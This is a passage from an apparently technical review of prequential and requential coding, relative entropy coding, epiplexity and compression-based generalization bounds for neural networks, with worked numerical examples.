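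These correlations are weaker support for the theory than they look, because the regret and the gap are nearly the same measurement. The gap is the loss on test images minus the final training loss. The regret per image is the average loss on each block before training on it, minus the same final training loss. In these experiments, the last block holds about 12% of the images and is encoded by a network trained only on the other 88%, so the loss on that block is already close to a test loss. The correlation would probably be high even if the regret had nothing to do with description length. Comparing the regret with a code length obtained independently would be more informative.

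The method estimates the gap without setting aside a test set, but it requires a series of training runs on larger and larger portions of the data, while ordinary training requires only one run.

### Learning speed, blocks and order

The prequential estimate measures how much data a network needed to reach its final state. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) accordingly treats a model as simple if a network learns it from few examples. But learning speed also depends on the training method.

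*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) gives an example of what the area under the loss curve captures. Each image overlaid three handwritten digits, in red, green and blue, and the red digit was the label. Some networks received only the red channel, some received red and green, and some received all three. After training on 100,000 images, held-out accuracy did not clearly favor any of them, but the prequential code was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter for the red-only networks. Nearly all of the difference arose in the first 2,000 images, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the extra digits.

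A poor optimizer also makes the area larger. Suppose one optimizer needs twice as many tokens as another to reach any given loss. In the worked example, this doubles both D₀ and the data needed to reach the same final loss. The estimate then doubles from 78 to 156 million bits, even though the final network predicts no better.

Large networks often do worse than chance at first because they overfit the first few examples. In Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR10 run, the network needed fewer bits per label than the raw labels after about 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't fall to that of the raw labels until 5,000 images. When they let the sender encode each block with whichever of several models did best on it, the total for the dataset fell from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Choosing among stopping times for a single network gave 34.9 kilobits. Test accuracy stayed at 93.3%, so nearly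 a quarter of the original code length came from bad early predictions.

Retraining after every example takes too much compute, so researchers retrain the network once per block of examples, and the block size affects the estimate. Blier and Ollivier retrained only when the amount of data had doubled, which for MNIST meant after 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 images. Labels late in a block take more bits to encode because the predictions come from an outdated network. For the worked loss curve, doubling blocks raise the estimate by 40%, from 78 to 109 million bits, while the total code grows by only about 1% if E is 1.69. The estimate is the small remainder left after subtracting from a large total, so a modest error in the total changes the estimate by a large percentage.

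Bornschein and colleagues compared ways of updating the network, running up to 250 randomly chosen configurations for each. The established approach trains a new network from scratch for each block. Continuing to train one network on small batches of new data, while replaying old examples, usually gave the shortest codes for a given amount of computation. The exception was CIFAR-100 when a lot of computation was available. The methods compared similarly in control runs with other optimizers. They also adjusted the network's confidence as new labels arrived, because a confident wrong prediction adds many bits to the code. Their codes were much shorter than earlier ones for the same datasets, which shows how much the earlier lengths depended on the training method.

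The order of the data can change the result too. In Shannon's theory, two messages carry the same total information in either order, but a learner with limited computation can find one order much harder. Finzi and colleagues note that language models compress English better from left to right than in reverse. They also give the example of two prime numbers and their product. If the primes come first, the product follows by multiplication, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring it.

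The order of the data also affects the subtraction. With well-shuffled data, the loss on the last batch is a good estimate of the final network's loss on the whole training set. But if a run ends with unusually easy text, the last loss is too low, which makes the area between it and the loss curve too large. Finzi and colleagues therefore computed the final network's loss on the whole training set for a run in which the mix of data changed during training.

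Despite these problems, the estimate can be useful for ranking datasets. Finzi and colleagues compared it with requential coding, which yields an actual code for a trained network. They tested both methods on cellular automata, artificial inference tasks, text, chess games and images. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, but the two methods ranked the datasets similarly, especially within groups of datasets where learning followed a similar course.

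## Requential coding: recording only what a teacher adds

A prequential code has to reproduce the exact training data, so it keeps growing after the network has stopped learning. A different sample from the same source would have produced a network about as good, so most of the bits describe details of the sample that hardly affect how good the network is.

Qiu and colleagues designed requential coding to avoid this overhead. The network trains on samples of its own output, and the sender transmits only enough information to identify those samples. Their method also reduces a second overhead. At every step, a prequential code includes extra bits for the whole gap between the network's predictions and the true distribution, although one training step closes only a small part of it.

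### Sending any sample instead of a particular one

The method relies on relative entropy coding (relative entropy is another name for KL divergence). The sender and receiver both know a distribution P, but only the sender knows a second distribution Q. The goal is for the receiver to get a random sample from Q, and any sample will do.

Suppose the letters A, B, C and D each have probability 1/4 under P, but have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 under Q. The sender and receiver use a shared seed to generate the same list of letters from P. The sender then uses rejection sampling, going down the list and accepting each letter with a probability proportional to Q/P, scaled so that the largest acceptance probability is 1.

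| Position | Letter | Chance of acceptance | Random number from 0 to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.25 | 0.62 | reject |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | 0.81 | reject |
| 3 | A | 1.00 | 0.37 | accept |

The sender transmits the number 3, and the receiver looks up the third letter on its own copy of the list. Each position yields an accepted A with probability 1/4, an accepted B with probability 1/8, and an accepted C or D with probability 1/16 each. These probabilities are in the same proportions as Q, so the accepted letter is a sample from Q.

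Flamich and Gündüz (2026), in *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes*, compare this to a Renaissance cipher that hid a message in a page of text and revealed it through a card with holes. In their version, the sender and receiver own the same book, and the sender cuts the holes to fit the existing text.

The method saves nothing on a single letter. Half of all candidates pass, so the position takes 2 bits on average, the same as sending a letter with a code built for P. The saving comes from sending many letters at once, so that each candidate on the shared list is a whole batch. For a batch of 1,000 letters, the code built for P takes 2,000 bits, but the KL divergence between Q and P is only 250 bits.

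Rejection sampling needs about 1,000 bits to record the position, far more than 250, because it divides every acceptance probability by the largest ratio of Q to P, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a batch of 1,000 As. Flamich and Gündüz point out that the procedure can also reject a candidate and then accept an identical one later in the list.

A method by Li and El Gamal avoids this waste. It gives each candidate a random number that tends to grow along the list, multiplies it by P/Q for that candidate, and picks the candidate with the lowest result. This favors candidates that are likely under Q and come early. With a suitable code for the position, the average length is at most

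KL(Q ‖ P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q ‖ P)) + 5.21 bits

which is about 271 bits for the batch of 1,000 letters. The logarithm can't be removed entirely. Theis and Yosri (2021), in *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples*, cite a proof that some distributions need a logarithmic overhead whatever the method.

The sender in the volume-based code described earlier similarly picked one setting of the weights from a shared random list. Theis and Yosri note that Havasi and colleagues had already used relative entropy coding to compress models. Requential coding applies relative entropy coding to the training data instead.

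### The encoder and the decoder

The network to be compressed is the student. The teacher is a second network that usually trains on real data. Both must be generative models, which can produce samples and assign probabilities to them. The sender and receiver agree on the student's starting weights, its learning rule, a seed, the batch size and the number of steps. They then perform four operations at each step t, where P_t is the student and Q_t is the teacher.

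| Operation | Encoder (sender) | Decoder (receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up the list | derives shared random numbers from the seed and t | does the same |
| 2. Handle the message | uses Q_t to select one batch from those P_t generates, and writes its position as message m_t | reads m_t |
| 3. Get the batch | takes the batch X_t at that position | generates X_t from P_t |
| 4. Train | updates the student on X_t to get P_{t+1} | does the same |

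As in prequential coding, the two copies stay identical, so the receiver ends up with the student's exact weights. The receiver never sees the teacher or the real data. It also doesn't have to generate the rejected candidates, because a suitable random number generator can jump straight to any position.

Summing the bound above over all the steps gives the expected code length:

code length ≤ Σ [KL(Q_t ‖ P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)) + 5.21]

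Suppose the KL divergence between the teacher and student is 0.05 bits per token, and each batch has 524,288 tokens. The divergence is then about 26,200 bits per batch, and the other terms add at most 35 bits. Over 2 billion tokens, the code takes about 100 million bits, or 1 bit per parameter for a network with 100 million parameters. The formula includes neither the number of parameters nor the entropy of the text.

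Researchers can calculate the code length without running the encoder by drawing each batch directly from the teacher, which gives batches with the same distribution as the encoder's, and adding up the KL divergences. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 1.33 times if the teacher's checkpoints already exist. Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower than ordinary training, because the teacher has to keep generating samples.

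The length of an actual message would vary around the expected value. For a 100-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb, Qiu and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that this variation is below 1% of the total by the end of training.

### Keeping the teacher slightly ahead

The code length depends heavily on the choice of teacher. Every batch takes many bits to encode when the teacher is much better than the student. A teacher identical to the student adds no bits, but the student learns nothing from it.

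Finzi and colleagues show that if the teacher never changes and already matches the true distribution, the requential code length roughly equals the prequential estimate, because every step adds the student's whole remaining gap from that distribution. This result gives the prequential estimate a second justification and explains why it is usually larger than the code length obtained with a teacher that improves along with the student.

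A teacher close to the student gives a shorter code because, for small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference. Halving the difference between teacher and student therefore cuts the bits needed per step to about a quarter. Even if the student then needs twice as many steps, the total falls by about half.

In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture, starting weights and training settings as the student, so the divergence starts at zero. They then shorten the code in two ways.

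The first is teacher smoothing. Random variation in the training batches makes the teacher's weights fluctuate from step to step, and training the student to follow these fluctuations would take extra bits. The researchers therefore generate the student's batches from a running average of the teacher's recent weights.

The second is iso-loss projection. Two networks can have the same loss but make quite different predictions, and differences between the teacher and student add bits even where they don't improve the loss. At certain steps, the researchers pause the student and copy its weights and optimizer state into the teacher. They then train the teacher on real data until it regains the loss it had before the copy, which usually leaves it closer to the student than before. They do this at steps 100, 150, 225 and so on, with each interval 1.5 times as long as the last. The projection adds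 no bits, because the student receives no batches during the pause.

In an earlier version, Finzi and colleagues set a maximum KL divergence between teacher and student, and froze the teacher whenever the divergence exceeded it, until the student caught up. Qiu and colleagues expect that better teachers could shorten the code substantially. Current figures are therefore upper bounds that depend on how well the teacher is tuned.

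### Comparison with other codes

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with about 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The datasets were OpenWebText, split into single characters; CIFAR-5M, small images converted to grayscale, with one token per pixel; and FineWeb, split into words and pieces of words.

The requential code needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Teacher smoothing and iso-loss projection shortened the requential code further without making the student worse. On all three datasets, the final code was shorter than 400 million bits, the size of the weights at 4 bits each, and on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M it was much shorter. The prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits the weights take up at 32 bits each. Even the prequential estimate was well above the length of the requential code.

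The comparison is slightly uneven because the teacher needs extra real data during iso-loss projection. Teachers trained on up to 5 billion real tokens for OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M, and up to 20 billion for FineWeb. The extra data doesn't explain the main result, since the basic version without projection also used far fewer bits per token than the prequential code.

For their 4-bit reference, Qiu and colleagues generously assumed that rounding causes no loss of performance, which real methods don't achieve. But the reference is also weak, because finished weights can be compressed below 4 bits each. Deep Compression reduced AlexNet to less than 1 bit per weight, though AlexNet may have been easier to compress than a modern language model.

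Training a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter is roughly compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The requential code for models trained at this ratio takes close to 1 bit per parameter, or about 0.05 bits per real token. This code length limits how much the student can have memorized to under a third of the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured for random data.

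As compute-optimal models grow, the total code gets longer, but the number of bits per parameter falls. This fall follows a power law fitted to the five largest models on each of CIFAR-5M and FineWeb. Qiu and colleagues use the code lengths to derive guarantees about performance on new data and to rank datasets by how much a model can learn from them.

### Larger models with shorter codes

Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, whereas a code that stores weights normally gets longer as a network grows. They trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M, and models with 14 million to 1 billion on FineWeb. For each model, they measured the number of bits needed to reach the final loss of the smallest model in the comparison. For the largest models, this was well below 1 bit per parameter.

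This is because larger models learn more from each token. They reach a given loss after fewer batches, so the sender has fewer selections to transmit.

The result applies to large models stopped early. If training continues, a large model reaches a lower loss and its code keeps growing. The target loss also puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. On OpenWebText, the smallest model had nearly 3,000 real tokens per parameter, so much of its code probably came from slow progress near the end of training. But this can't explain the whole effect, because the larger models had a lower loss at every code length compared, not just at the target loss.

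Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, showed the same pattern. The researchers trained groups of one, two, four and eight 77-million-parameter networks on FineWeb. All the networks in a group trained on the same batches and differed only in their random starting weights, so a single stream of messages could rebuild the whole group. The averaged predictions were less noisy than any one network's and stayed closer to the teacher's, which reduced the KL divergence. Larger groups therefore needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single network. By contrast, storing eight networks at 4 bits per weight takes eight times as much space as storing one.

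These codes require more computation from the receiver, who has to train the large model or the whole ensemble. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation explains part of the saving. They suggest that small models might also get shorter codes if a larger model helped to encode their training data.

### Limits of the method

The code describes the student, whose weights differ from the teacher's. In the earlier example of a single pass over a million random labels, with the images known to both sides, the teacher's weights probably identify the exact list of labels. But the student can train on a different random list, which takes almost no bits to specify, and predict just as well, so the code is short. If the teacher instead makes many passes and the student learns to reproduce the same labels, the code must contain the labels' 10 million bits.

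The student may also lack some of the teacher's rarer behavior. If a teacher behaves unusually only after a phrase that it generates once in 10 billion tokens, a training set of 2 billion tokens probably won't include that phrase. The student is then unlikely to learn the behavior, and the code length won't reflect it.

Measuring the code also requires a new training run, whereas quantization works directly on a finished network. Someone who has only a model's final weights can use that model as a fixed teacher, but the code will be longer than with a teacher that stays close to the student.

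Actually transmitting a model is far too slow at full batch size, because the sender needs about 2^KL candidates to find a suitable one, or about 2^26,200 for each batch in the example above. Flamich and Gündüz cite a theorem that, for any exact method of picking samples from a shared list, the average number of candidates grows at least exponentially with the information sent. Flamich (2025), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, estimates that most basic versions would need thousands of years to encode even a thumbnail-sized image. Faster methods exist for some special distributions, such as that of a single number with simple noise added.

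The sender can save time by splitting each batch into blocks and sending one message per block, but each message adds overhead. The table applies Qiu and colleagues' formulas to the example above, with a constant divergence of 0.05 bits per token.

| Tokens per message | Candidates per message | Total code, in bits | Encoding time, in ordinary training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | about 2^26,200 | 100 million | impossible |
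| 400 | about 1 million | 170 million | about 700,000 |
| 200 | about 1,000 | 221 million | about 685 |
| 100 | 32 | 308 million | about 23 |

Even the code in the last row is shorter than the weights stored at 4 bits each, though 23 training runs is a lot of computation to save 92 million bits, or about 11 MB. Decoding takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run, whatever the block size. The measured code lengths are valid upper bounds even though encoding is slow, because an upper bound only requires that a code of that length exists and that a receiver can decode it.

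The code also never gets shorter during training. If a student learns facts early and later training overwrites them, the messages used to teach those facts stay in the code, because the receiver must repeat every step to reach the final weights. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to remove this forgotten information, so a long code may mean that the student contains a lot of information, or that it learned things and then lost them.

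## Structure that depends on the computing budget

None of these codes solves the puzzle of the self-play network. A program of perhaps 100 kilobytes can reproduce that network's weights if it runs long enough to repeat the training.

### Earlier attempts to separate structure from noise

Theorists had long looked for a measure that would count the patterns in an object but not its noise. Finzi and colleagues review two such measures: sophistication, which they credit to Koppel in 1988, and logical depth, which Bennett introduced the same year.

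Sophistication splits the description of a string x into two steps. The first gives a set S that contains x, and the second picks x out of that set. If S captures all the patterns in x, then x looks like a random member of S. One version of the definition is

sophistication of x = the smallest K(S) for which K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S, |S| is the number of members, and c is a small allowance. For a record of 10,000 coin flips, S can be the set of all 10,000-bit strings, which a very short program describes. For a string of 10,000 ones, S can contain just that string. Both have low sophistication, as they should.

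Unfortunately, AlphaZero's weights also have low sophistication. If S contains only the weights, the program that repeats the training describes S, so the sophistication is at most about 100 kilobytes. Finzi and colleagues give the similar example of two fluids mixing, where a program with unlimited time could simulate the complex-looking swirls from simple starting conditions.

Strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given proof system has a limit, often only a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any specific string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds it. A proof of high sophistication would also prove high complexity, so the same limit applies.

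Logical depth is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print a string. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, because the known short program that produces them has to play millions of games. But depth doesn't measure how much there was to learn, because it counts steps instead of bits.

Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work either. Another version of the definition describes x by a program p and an input d, and requires p to halt on every input. Without this requirement, p could be a general interpreter that runs whatever program d contains, and the same short p would work for every string. But an interpreter that stops when time runs out always halts, so it meets the requirement. Everything specific to the string then goes into d, and every string has the same small sophistication.

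### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues avoid the loophole by requiring the model to assign probabilities. Let X be a random dataset of n bits and T(n) the maximum number of steps. A program P qualifies if, within T(n) steps, it can calculate the probability it gives to any possible dataset, and can also draw a sample from the same distribution. Among these programs, let P* be the one that minimizes

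|P| + the average of −log₂ P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. If there is a tie, the shortest program wins. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average of −log₂ P*(X). An interpreter no longer helps, because calculating the probability of a dataset would require finding the inputs that produce it, which usually takes far too long.

Three simple sources, each producing a million bits, show how the definitions work. The first outputs only ones, and the second flips a fair coin for each bit. The third is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips.

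| Source | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity of a typical output | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0 | tiny | 0 | tiny |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | tiny |
| Generator with a 256-bit seed | at most 256 | about 256 plus the generator's code | almost 1,000,000 | tiny |

For the ones, a very short program gives the only possible string a probability of 1. For the coin flips, a very short program gives every string the same probability, and no program does better on average.

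For the generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that H_T is at least n − 2 − nε and S_T is at most c + nε for any polynomial time limit. The term c is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage any fast program has in telling the output from coin flips, which is negligible for a secure generator. The proof is by contradiction. If a fast program often gave the generator's outputs a much higher probability than other strings, it could tell them apart from coin flips, and the generator would not be secure. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds would reveal the pattern, but no realistic computing budget allows it.

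The generator is deterministic, yet it turns 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into almost a million. Shannon entropy can't grow this way, and Kolmogorov complexity can grow only by the length of the generator's code. Finzi and colleagues also show that if a short, fast program can undo a one-to-one transformation, the transformation adds at most about that program's length to the total of S_T and H_T, provided the time limit allows for running it. They therefore recommend making synthetic training data with procedures that are hard to reverse, although the generator is also hard to reverse and adds only noise.

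### How much structure theory guarantees

All three sources have almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some other sources grows with n, but they only guarantee growth in proportion to log n, which is about 40 bits for a trillion bits of data.

Even this result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are fast to compute but that no fast program can reverse. Much of cryptography relies on this assumption, which nobody has proved.

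The proof uses a source that outputs a random string x followed by a scrambled version of x, where the scrambling depends on a secret key of m bits. A program that contains the key predicts the scrambled part perfectly, but the scrambled part looks like noise to a fast program without the key. Each short program can predict well for only a small fraction of the keys, and there are too few short programs to cover them all. So at least one key must need a longer program, though the proof doesn't show which.

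The guarantee is weak partly because the standard security assumption is weak. It makes the fraction of keys that one program covers eventually smaller than any inverse power of m, which is enough to rule out programs of about log m bits. If the fraction shrank exponentially with m, the same argument would rule out programs with lengths proportional to m. In either case, we can only find out how much structure real data contains by experiment.

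### Three automata and a short exact solution

In the experiments, the researchers search only among neural networks. They estimate the model's length with prequential or requential coding. They measure time in arithmetic operations, counting about 6 per parameter for each training token and 2 per parameter for each token encoded afterwards. For each budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total code.

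The first experiments used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. A transformer was given a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset contained 100 million tokens of final rows.

| Rule | Next state of a cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
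|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbor | quickly reaches its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbor's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | doesn't fall | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | its own state, flipped if either neighbor is 1 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 is easy because the 48 flips cancel out, so if the row wraps around, the final row is the starting row shifted by 48 cells. Rules 30 and 54 have almost identical descriptions and take equally long to run, but the networks learned nothing from rule 30 and a great deal from rule 54. Rule 54 produces small patterns called gliders that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network can make partial predictions by learning how they behave.

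In a second experiment, which ran rule 54 for 64 steps, some networks predicted only the final row. Others, called looped models, also wrote out an intermediate row every four steps. These rows counted toward both the code length and the computing budget. At small budgets, predicting the final row directly gave the shorter code, and epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, the looped model suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think it had learned to apply the rule itself, a short exact solution that smaller budgets didn't allow. Versions that wrote out fewer intermediate rows had no advantage.

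*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to markets and describes another way to lose it. A risk model can learn a lot from simulated market data, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the data's epiplexity conditional on that code can collapse.

Applying the definition literally gives a different result for the automata. Simulating the whole 48-step dataset takes about 5 billion cell updates, while a trained network with a million parameters needs about 200 trillion operations just to encode the final rows. Any budget that allows such a network therefore also allows a simulator a few lines long, which predicts the final rows perfectly for all three rules. The true epiplexity and time-bounded entropy at that budget are therefore both close to zero.

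The experiments instead measure what a transformer has to learn if its training doesn't find the simulator. Finzi and colleagues mention this variant of the definition, which allows only models that a given architecture and training method can reach. They expect that considering only networks will usually make little difference to the results, but it completely changes the results for the automata.

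### The self-play puzzle again

The epiplexity of AlphaZero's chess depends on the computing budget. With enough time for an exhaustive search, a short program can play perfectly, so there is little structure to learn. With a realistic budget, no known short program that plays perfectly finishes in time, and a good player needs something like AlphaZero's network. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation itself produced the information in the network's weights.

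This works only if the budget is smaller than the compute used to train AlphaZero. With a larger budget, the program that repeats the training and then plays is also allowed, and the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games falls back to about 100 kilobytes. But learning from finished games should take much less compute than producing them, which occupied 5,000 processors. There is probably a range of budgets large enough to train a network on the games but too small to repeat the self-play, and epiplexity should be high in that range. Finzi and colleagues didn't measure it for AlphaZero, so this prediction is untested.

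### Predictors that need more than the generator

A model can also need structure that the process generating its data never used. Finzi and colleagues use an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader predicting the murderer's name in a mystery novel has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first.

The test ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid up to five cells at the beginning of the starting row. The generating program only has to apply the rule and delete some cells, but the predictor has to account for what the hidden cells might have been. Five hidden cells have 32 possible combinations of values, and each cell of the final row that the network sees can rule some of them out.

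With h hidden cells, the loss settled at about h bits per example, the lowest possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were checking every possibility, though the researchers didn't confirm that it does. Epiplexity rose with h.

In an easier version, each example contained a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using that table. The researchers hid part of the table. The network could look up the visible probabilities but had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. It learned to look up probabilities before it learned to estimate them. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was hidden, because the network then needed both skills. The program that generated the data never estimates probabilities, since it has the whole table.

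Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that the best predictor can be arbitrarily longer than the program that generates the data, even if the predictor has more time. With unlimited time, this gap in length disappears, because a short program can run the generator on every possible input and count the results.

### The order of the data

Hiding cells makes prediction harder by removing information, but rearranging the data can also make it harder. For one-way functions that are one-to-one, Finzi and colleagues prove that total time-bounded entropy is higher when the output is predicted before the input than when the input is predicted first. As n grows, the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. They saw a similar effect with eight steps of rule 30, which is believed to be hard to reverse. A transformer predicted the final row from the starting row as well as possible, but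 did not predict the starting row from the final row as well as possible.

They then trained models with 1 to 160 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess, in one of two formats. In the moves-first format, the final position comes after the moves and follows mechanically from them. In the board-first format, the model sees the final position and must predict the moves that led to it. The two formats gave similar results at small computing budgets, but at larger budgets the board-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity.

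To test whether the additional structure was useful, the researchers fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model from each format on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first model was significantly more accurate at classifying positions into nine categories by which side was ahead and by how much.

Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer understanding of the board. A simpler explanation may be that the evaluation task resembles board-first training, since both give the model a board and ask it to predict what comes next. The moves-first model had seen boards only at the end of a game, so it had never had to predict anything from a complete board. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which instead gave the models a sequence of moves. A fairer test would compare datasets that differ in epiplexity but resemble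 the new task equally closely.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess, then images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total.

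Qiu and colleagues later repeated part of this comparison with their improved requential code, again using 5 billion tokens per dataset. Text had the longest code, and images had a shorter but still substantial one. Random strings and simple repeating strings both had very short codes, which is a useful check because neither contains much to learn. The full prequential code, by contrast, was about as long for random strings as for images and text. The two studies share several researchers and a similar method, so their agreement doesn't show that another method would rank text and images the same way.

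For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws and the prequential estimate. With unlimited computation, the estimate approaches the area formula from the section on prequential coding. Their fitted constants give these values for a trillion tokens:

| Data | Limiting estimate, in billions of bits |
|---|---|
| Language | 90 |
| Images, as codes for patches | 14 |
| Video, as codes for patches | 7.5 |
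| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 5 |
| Images, as 8 × 8 pixels | 1.3 |

The constants for language come from a different study than the rest, and a token can be a piece of a word or a pixel value, so the exact ratios mean little. How images are split into tokens also matters a great deal. Finzi and colleagues suggest that codes for patches let a model focus on what an image shows rather than its individual pixels.

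Epiplexity also depends on the computing budget and the amount of data. In the fitted law for language, when computation is scarce, a tenfold increase raises the estimate by about 55%. More data also justifies a longer model, because the model's length is counted only once, while better predictions save bits on every token. The epiplexities of different datasets are therefore comparable only at the same dataset size and computing budget.

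A measure of learnable structure could help developers choose training data. Finzi and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens. One model used a method that favors the parts of the data currently producing the fastest drop in loss. Compared with ordinary sampling, this raised the prequential estimate of epiplexity and improved results on other tasks. The result is encouraging, but the method comes close to maximizing the estimate directly, and one comparison can't show that the higher epiplexity caused the improvement. Training a model to seek out epiplexity would also be difficult. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither estimator provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute.

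### Measured structure and useful structure

Epiplexity is by definition a static quantity that doesn't depend on how learning happens, as *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it, but every measurement uses a particular architecture and optimizer. Finzi and colleagues list both as sources of error, along with imperfect training settings and the limited number of network sizes they could try. They expect large differences between datasets to remain despite these errors. That is plausible for the difference between text and random strings, but less certain for the difference between text and images, because their transformer processed each image as a single sequence of pixels and a network designed for images might learn a different amount.

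Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. For example, a network that learns to reconstruct hidden cells under rule 30 acquires real structure that is useful for almost nothing else.

If every image gets a fresh random label, the labels have almost no epiplexity given the images, no matter how many a network could memorize. Arbitrary facts that recur are harder to exclude. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, and if it recurs throughout the training data, a network that stores it saves bits each time. Both estimators then count the phone number as structure, as they would a rule of grammar.

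## From a short code to a guarantee about new data

Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn in a dataset. The code length of the trained network limits how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. Any valid code gives such a limit, however long it takes to decode, so a requential code can be used just as a quantized weight file can.

### Deriving the bound

Take one network h, chosen before anyone collects the data. Its risk R(h) is its average loss on new examples, and its training risk R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples. Assume that the examples are independent draws from one source and that every loss lies between 0 and Δ. For an error rate, Δ is 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by more than t is at most

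e^(−2nt²/Δ²)

This argument fails for a trained network, because training uses the examples to select a network that does well on them. With enough candidates, some will do well by luck. We therefore require the limit to hold for all candidates at once. The probability that it fails for at least one candidate is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities (the union bound), so we divide a total failure probability of δ among the candidates.

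The code sets the shares. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another. By a theorem called the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1 over all candidates, where L(h) is the code length of h in bits. Each network can therefore have a share of δ × 2^(−L(h)). Setting Hoeffding's limit equal to this share and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

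R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a long code gets a tiny share of the failure probability, so it needs a wide margin. Sender and receiver must agree on the code before the data arrive. Otherwise, they could wait until the network is trained and then give it a one-bit code.

If a network makes no training errors, a similar argument gives a tighter limit. A fixed network with an error rate of ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn), so dividing δ in the same way limits the error rate to (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

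The table gives both limits for a million examples, with δ = 0.05 and Δ = 1.

| Code length in bits | Largest gap, general case | Largest error rate, no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 7,200 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 32 million (a million raw 32-bit weights) | 3.3 | 22 |

With a code of 100,000 bits, a network with a training error of 5% has an error of at most 24% on new data. Using the raw weights as the code only limits the gap between training error and error on new data to 3.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. In general, the limit on the gap reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example, and halving it requires a code about a quarter as long.

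The random-label network from the first section belongs in the row for 10 million bits. It gets its training labels right and almost all new ones wrong, which the theorem rules out for a network with a short code, except in the 5% of cases where the guarantee can fail.

### From one network to many

PAC-Bayes theory generalizes this bound by replacing the single network with a probability distribution Q over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) A second distribution P, chosen before the data arrive, takes the place of the code. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a version by David McAllester for error rates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

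average risk under Q ≤ average training risk under Q + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

with the KL divergence in nats. If Q contains only one network and P gives it a probability of 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2, and the bound is almost the same as before.

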